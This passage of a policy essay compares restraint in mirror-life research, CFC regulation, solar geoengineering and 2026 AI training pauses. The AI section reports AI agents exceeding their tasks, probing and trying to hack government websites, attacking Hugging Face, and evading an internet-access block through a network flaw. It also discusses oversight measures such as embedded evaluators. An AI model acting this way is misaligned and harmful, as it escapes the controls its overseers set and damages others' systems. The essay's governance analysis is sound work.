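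Zhu proposes waiting for a checkpoint, when scientists first assemble biological parts into an ordinary cell that can reproduce on its own. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act. In July 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which they built from nonliving ingredients and which grows and divides. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that SpudCell needs a lot of outside help and breaks down after about five generations. It therefore falls short of Zhu's checkpoint, but governments that plan to wait for the checkpoint may have less time than they expected.

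Others doubt the danger itself. Sugars called glycans occur in both mirror-image forms in nature, and the immune system can recognise both, so it might detect a mirror bacterium by its glycans. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, puts the threat at "about position 382" on a list of possible harms to humanity. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist interviewed in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), points out that nobody knows whether mirror organisms could survive outside carefully controlled conditions.

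These doubts weaken the case for broad restrictions more than the case against creating the organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions. Someone who thought the worst outcome had only a 1% chance of happening could still oppose building a mirror bacterium, because society would give up little by not building it. Society would give up more by banning mirror ribosomes, so that ban needs better evidence.

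### Why some pauses are easier to keep

| | Recombinant DNA | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could proceed** | Few laboratories at first, then many | Many laboratories and clinics | Nobody yet |
| **Commercial value** | Large | Uncertain, possibly large | Small for the organism, larger for mirror molecules |
| **What research has shown** | The danger was smaller than feared | Editing can damage chromosomes | Little direct evidence so far |
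| **Did restraint hold?** | Yes, until rules replaced it | One scientist is known to have broken it | Yes, so far |

A pause is harder to maintain when more people could break it, because one may be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person able to do an experiment has a 0.1% chance of trying it in a given year. The chance that somebody tries it that year is about 1% if there are ten such people and about 63% if there are a thousand. Embryo editing is closer to the thousand-person case because it uses common equipment and skills. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to speed up the creation of mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few people could raise that much, and it would be hard to spend in secret, but the cost will probably fall as the science improves.

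Money affects the three cases differently. The profits from recombinant DNA gave scientists a reason to agree on rules quickly, so they could go back to work. A company that hopes to sell edited embryos has a reason to look for a country that allows such sales. Nobody expects to make much money from a mirror bacterium itself, which is one reason its supporters could give it up, and they had not yet built companies or careers around a working product.

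A pause is also easier to end if scientists can use the time to find out how dangerous the work is. They tested recombinant bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory, and the results justified relaxing the rules. They can check edited embryos for damage without starting a pregnancy. Research published in 2020 found that CRISPR could make human embryos lose large parts of a chromosome or a whole one, which strengthened the case for waiting. But no laboratory test can show how an edit will affect someone over a lifetime.

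Scientists can learn something about mirror life without creating it. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Fady wants researchers to use harmless mirror molecules to test whether the immune system would notice such bacteria, which should require only an ordinary laboratory and some funding. In November 2026, Nield reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms (*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, 2026). There may be time for more such work, since Glickstein estimates that mirror organisms are 10 to 30 years away (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026). But researchers would have to make a complete mirror bacterium to settle whether it is safe, and the pause is meant to prevent that.

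## CFCs and solar geoengineering: restraint after harm and before use

Biologists called for restraint on mirror bacteria before anyone had made any. The first serious warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came more than forty years after their invention. These gases, once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, but nobody has yet used it on a scale that could change the climate. Both technologies act on the whole atmosphere, so a few countries or companies could affect everyone.

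### A chemical that seemed safe

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors found that CFCs worked well as coolants and neither burned nor poisoned people. CFCs also hardly reacted with anything, which looked like another advantage. Manufacturers later put them into spray cans, air conditioners, foam and cleaning fluids. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air far from any factory, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

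In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out where the gases would go. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). It then gives up the stolen atom to a loose oxygen atom and is free to start again:

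Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they barely react with other substances, but that stability also let them reach the stratosphere intact. The chlorine they release there is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

A company that sold a refrigerator in 1950 put the ozone layer at risk entirely through ignorance rather than by choice. Further routine testing would not have revealed the danger, because the harm took place many kilometres up and depended on chemistry that nobody had connected with refrigerators.

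### When production became a knowing choice

Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss but had not measured any. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed harm to health. Meanwhile it campaigned against early regulation, and its chairman reportedly dismissed the theory as science fiction. Many American consumers gave up spray cans anyway. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. Most other countries did little, and growing use of CFCs in cooling, foam and electronics soon offset the drop in aerosols.

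The companies had some grounds for asking governments to wait. In 1976, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. Later panels raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2 to 4% in 1984. By the early 1980s the problem seemed to be shrinking, and DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes.

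In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because the models had missed a mechanism. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on the cloud particles let chlorine and bromine destroy ozone much faster. The academy had published its lowest estimate just before the Antarctic finding, and underestimating the loss had favoured continued production.

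CFC production became a knowing choice in 1974, when Molina and Rowland warned of the risk, or in March 1988 if a knowing choice requires strong evidence. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists tied ozone losses to CFCs. DuPont's chief executive told senators that month that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, but within weeks, after the panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The 1974 date matters more for assigning blame, because factories made more than half of all CFCs after that warning. Companies first made CFCs without knowing the danger, but most of the chlorine came after companies and governments had heard about the risk and decided to wait for proof.

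### Why governments could agree

On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999. Governments acted on a serious suspicion, since aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would identify chlorine as the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

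Unlike the scientists who had worried about recombinant DNA, the negotiators could measure the harm from the ground and from satellites, and voters understood skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and save it more than $1 trillion in the long run, even if no other country joined. By contrast, in the race between AI teams that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a team that takes precautions alone mostly helps its rivals to win.

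American companies feared that national rules would hand their markets to foreign rivals, so in 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits. DuPont said around then that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Bargaining was easier because there were few large producers. The producers with the best laboratories also stood to gain from a ban, since they could sell the replacements at a higher price.

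The treaty also made staying out costly. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that had not joined, and soon could not sell to them either. A country that hoped to profit from others' restraint would therefore have lost most of its customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. Its first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did within two years. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, about half of it carried over from earlier budgets, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

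Substitutes probably did the most to make all this affordable, but they created a new problem that the negotiators of 1987 largely set aside. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how CFCs and the first generation of substitutes were replaced by hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to extend the same treaty to cut HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

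### The factories that cheated

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow foam for insulation. In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported, based on air samples, that somebody was still making it. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys about 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 65,000. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been declining, and annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012.

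CFC-11 was more concentrated in the northern hemisphere, and samples from Hawaii pointed to a source in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who admitted using it because it was cheaper. In 2019 researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

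Outsiders could discover the cheating without entering a Chinese factory because CFC-11 spreads through air that anyone can sample. The Soviet anthrax plant, by contrast, stayed secret for years because outsiders could not examine the patients. Even so, detecting the CFC-11 emissions took about five years, and data from the monitoring stations could account for only around half of the increase because the stations do not cover the whole world. The offenders were also small companies with little to gain, and their government did not want to defend them, though a state that wanted the gas for its army might have responded differently.

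The monitoring now has gaps that a future violator could exploit. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At the November meeting, members discussed adding stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the arrangements. They also considered HFC-23, a by-product and very strong greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report. Finding this discrepancy has evidently not been enough to end it, since members only asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

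### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the gases already in the air last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen only about a third of the way back from its peak around 2000. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, nearly eighty years after the treaty was signed, and by about 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

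One year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. That hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10 to 20%) larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

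Part of the remaining danger comes from an exemption that lets chemical companies use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The actual share is higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade. As in 1974, governments must decide what to do about a use they had thought harmless, but they now have a treaty they can amend.

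### A cheap way to cool the planet

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so. Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering, would use aircraft to produce the same effect. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling.

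AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines why nobody has used solar geoengineering. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and it looks at older technologies to learn whether people ever turn down something valuable. The paper estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, about a thousand times as much. But the benefit would be spread across the whole world, so no single actor could collect more than a small part of it.

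| Who might act | What they could gain | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries together | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | Agreeing on something so controversial |
| One large country | Around $10 billion a year, after costs | Too little research to know that the risks are small |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Dikes and levees cost the same or less |
| An oil company | Keeping its market | A backlash, for a marginal gain |

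The temptation was therefore much weaker than the headline figure suggests. AI Impacts' later essay, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance is this uncertainty about who stood to gain. The common fear that a billionaire or small state will act alone may also be exaggerated. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

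AI Impacts also states that geoengineering is much less risky than letting climate change continue, but this is disputed. Aerosols might shift rainfall. If they were offsetting 1°C of warming and the flights that spray them suddenly stopped, most of that degree would return within about a decade, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Researchers call this termination shock. A war or pandemic that grounded the aircraft would thus cause a second disaster. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, treat aerosol injection as a possible catastrophic risk in its own right.

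### How scientists and campaigners held it back

According to AI Impacts, opponents stopped geoengineering at three successive stages: publication, outdoor experiments and use. For decades climate scientists hardly wrote about the idea, partly because they feared that discussing a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, broke this taboo in 2006 with an essay that took the idea seriously. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009.

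Experiments remained rare. British researchers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, but abandoned the plan in 2012 after disputes over a patent and how to regulate such tests. A Harvard team wanted to release up to about 2 kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it spread and reacted. In 2021 the team planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

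The two kilograms of chalk could not have harmed the climate, but opponents objected to what the experiment might lead to, much as critics of mirror ribosomes worry about the next step. AI Impacts finds that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, that government funders tend to follow their advice, and that small groups of campaigners can block an individual test. Large countries are then unwilling to use a method that nobody has tried outdoors. One argument against experiments is that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

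This reasoning is less circular than it looks, because small experiments could answer only some of the questions. They might show how particles clump together or affect ozone, and volcanoes and computer models provide further evidence. But researchers cannot learn how years of injection would affect the monsoon by releasing a few kilograms of dust. As with mirror bacteria, only full-scale deployment would settle that question, and it would expose billions of people to the effects.

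Injected sulphur droplets would also help leftover chlorine from CFCs destroy ozone, because they provide surfaces for the same kind of reactions that take place on polar clouds. ScienceAlert reported the 2022 ozone assessment's warning that aerosol injection could reverse the ozone layer's recovery, and the 2026 edition, due in full at the end of the year, examines the effect again. Nobody had such knowledge about CFCs in 1928. Anyone who starts injecting sulphur will do so after these warnings were published, so any harm of the kinds already predicted will result from a knowing choice.

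### Companies, bans and the position in 2026

Private companies have moved faster than universities. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and sold "cooling credits" to customers. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particle and hopes to sell the technology to governments. It raised $60 million from investors in 2025. The same year a British government research agency committed about £57 million to a programme on cooling the climate that includes some small outdoor experiments.

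In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe that airliners already spray the public with secret chemicals. The bans are real restraint because they forbid something a company might profit from, but they rest partly on that false belief, and a state cannot control what other governments put into the stratosphere above it.

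By late 2026 the taboo among researchers had weakened considerably. In October more than 250 people from six continents met for three days in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call for a non-use agreement that would end public funding for the field. Joshua Elliott, whose initiative at the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the summit, thinks existing climate policy has failed and called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin". Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for a strategic edge while rules lag behind. If she is right, competitive pressure may be entering a field that had little of it.

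Others still defend abstention. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents research finding that international law weighs against solar geoengineering. It appeared two days after the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision. That outcome illustrates the difficulty, because the more governments fail to cut emissions, the stronger the case for geoengineering will look to them, whatever lawyers conclude.

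### Restraint or delay

The absence of large-scale use is not in itself good evidence of restraint. Aerosols would begin cooling the planet within months, so a government loses little by waiting until warming does more damage. AI Impacts makes this point in its essay, and adds that the point explains the lack of use better than the lack of research. No country yet has a fleet of aircraft that could carry enough material to the necessary height. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, written in December, Kushnir (2026) describes the world as undecided about using the technology, and wants better instruments in place before it decides.

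The taboo on solar geoengineering research was closer to genuine restraint. Scientists gave up publications, and the Harvard team lost years of work, over harms that would have fallen mainly on other people. But the taboo has weakened as the world has warmed, which suggests that it depended on the need seeming distant. The decisive test will come when a powerful government badly wants to cool the planet. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios in which policymakers may have to decide by 2036.

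Holding back research on solar geoengineering could be expensive. *Solar Radiation Management*, from the French international relations institute Ifri, cites a UN forecast that warming may peak between 2.2 and 3.6°C this century. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 20% chance that governments will want aerosols in 2045, and that these would then save $1 trillion a year, the low end of AI Impacts' range. If neglecting research delayed the start by five years, the expected loss would be 0.20 × 5 × $1 trillion, or $1 trillion. But if doing the research created a 1% chance of reckless use that did $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss from that use would also be $1 trillion. Nobody knows either probability well enough to say which expected loss is larger.

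People also disagree about how bad warming will be. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* says that warming's effects on human societies have so far been marginal, and that its author has come to doubt that even research is wise. On that view, restraint means giving up very little. CleanTechnica (2025), which also opposes geoengineering, quotes a Royal Society report that found robust evidence that globally coordinated use could lower temperatures, but significant uncertainty about how much cooling a given effort would produce.

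A ban on research into solar geoengineering might not prevent its use. Prospect describes a scenario in which extreme heat kills millions of people in India, and the government sends up planes with sulphur dioxide as an act of self-defence. A government in that position would probably use whatever method it had rather than wait ten years for experiments. With less prior research, it would know less about how that method would affect rainfall in neighbouring countries.

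## The slowing of AI training in 2026

Unlike solar geoengineering, AI already had a large industry that would lose money by waiting when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted governments to order a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading company stopped, no government imposed a moratorium, and over the next three years the companies trained far stronger models.

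Amodei later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. That is a good argument against pausing for the sake of research, but governments could also have used the time to write rules for testing and to work on verification, or ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement. By July 2026 Amodei and more than a thousand other people in the industry were warning that the world still lacked such tools.

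### The employees' statement

Anthropic had begun to discuss a conditional pause a month earlier. It required that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). One refusal would leave that requirement unmet, so Anthropic could endorse a pause without much risk of having to carry it out. Scientific American reported that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy.

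In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

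The signatories wanted a way for governments and companies to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing one before the government got involved. Another, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, but within weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training.

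### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the slowdown: its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI was therefore reacting both to behaviour it had not understood and to a capability it had deliberately created. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts, meaning work on its most advanced models, and moved resources to safety. It also set out to secure its research systems and extend the monitoring that had been missing from the July tests.

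AI's contribution to research kept growing. On 8 September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and hoped for a slowdown while the company was describing its progress towards automating research.

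### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned that general wish into a plan. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this part of the plan. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in a similar way. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with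 help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. He wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones too, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most in the short run, because if a company announced a pause but kept training in its own data centres, only someone with access to its systems would know. This makes a pause harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count in their silos.

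Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a country with slightly fewer missiles could still deter an attack, whereas a small lead in AI that improves itself might grow into a large one.

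### The response from rivals, the White House and the courts

Other executives supported him within days. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow down. OpenAI postponed its public share offering that year while it worked on safety, but Anthropic went ahead with its own.

President Trump pushed back, and ABC News reports that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. But his administration accepted some of the measures that a slowdown would need. In his November essay, Amodei praises the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

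The companies soon had a legal problem as well. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers by doing so. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but allows each to reach the same decision independently. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it slows down alone than if it first makes sure its rivals will do the same, but it may lose business to them. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but Amodei's joint speed limits would probably need government approval.

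### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched federal government websites and done more than they were asked to do. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this. The company promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

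Three days into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration because AI models develop new and unexpected properties at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue about them as rigorously as about an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

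Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days. That would put the stop at about 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it, so the pause lasted between six and 11 days. Experimental models had got around OpenAI's block on outside access by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company tightened security and barred internet access before it resumed training. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A pause this short gives a company enough time to fix a known network flaw but little time to find out why the models looked for one.

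### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The company had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation, and it wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses had followed incidents. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

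The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted an experimental rule that whenever it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable.

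Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers were not delayed too, the American companies would lose time equal to between an eighth and a quarter of that 6-to-12-month lead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which compares benchmark scores, puts the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best models on public sale, so six weeks would be about half of that gap.

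Readers had to take much of this on trust. In the discussion below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably by comparing how the company used its chips with its earlier plans.

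Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so this does not show that the delay did the company no harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors immediately punish any company that slows down.

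OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman also said the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved. Landymore finds it absurd that the head of a leading AI company should worry about the speed of AI as if someone else controlled it. The proposal also needs a way to measure how far a system exceeds people, which is difficult when the same model can be far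 ahead of them at mathematics and behind at other work.

### What carried on

METR, whose staff had helped investigate the July attack, also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. In early November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed the speedup largely to help from AI. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay applied only to pretraining, so it did not stop all progress.

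A pause in training does not prevent a company from selling models it has already trained, and releases also continued, at least until Anthropic paused its own. Astra's hacking ability had worried OpenAI in August, but by December the company was selling an updated version to the public, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was one of the strongest models available.

The money committed to AI also kept growing. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but companies that sign such leases evidently expect to need much more computing power.

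Competition with China intensified in some respects. On 19 November a new American rule began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Amodei supports such controls because he thinks a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful, but Chinese leaders may see them as proof that the United States is still racing.

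### How a legal speed limit would work

Amodei wants Congress to make companies assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could also block the training or release of models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. He insists that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

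Amodei's most unusual proposal is the speed limit. He suggests that no company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to draw a line between two ways of using AI to build AI. Companies have used models for years in small ways to help build the next ones, for example to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, and that successor the next, without any person taking part or understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

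In an invented example, a company needs 120 days to develop its next model with help from its old one. If a newly trained model doubles the speed of research, the company could finish in 60 days by using it from the start. If it waits 14 days before using the new model, it does 14 days of work with the old model and the remaining 106 days of work in 53 days, for a total of 67 days. The table shows how the total changes with longer waits and a stronger new model.

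| Waiting period | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

Anthropic's 14-day rule adds about 12% to development time when AI doubles the speed of research, but more than doubles development time when AI makes research ten times faster. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little at first and the most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people would most need time to check what a new model does. Companies could also use the new model for safety research during the wait.

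The rule would be easy to evade if it applied only to large improvements. A company could train a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and use each immediately. Evaluators would also have to distinguish work that makes models more capable from ordinary programming and safety research, even though the same code can serve all three.

### A draft treaty and three declarations

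Even a strict American law would not bind China, but a treaty could. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, track AI chips, and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

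The agreement includes a ban on research because a limit on computing power alone would weaken as training methods improved. The ban is also the hardest part to enforce, since a new training method may need only a small team and a modest number of chips, while a large data centre is difficult to hide. The researchers thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. A year later AI was doing much more of the research, which makes such a ban more important and harder to enforce.

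Governments have so far preferred broader statements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

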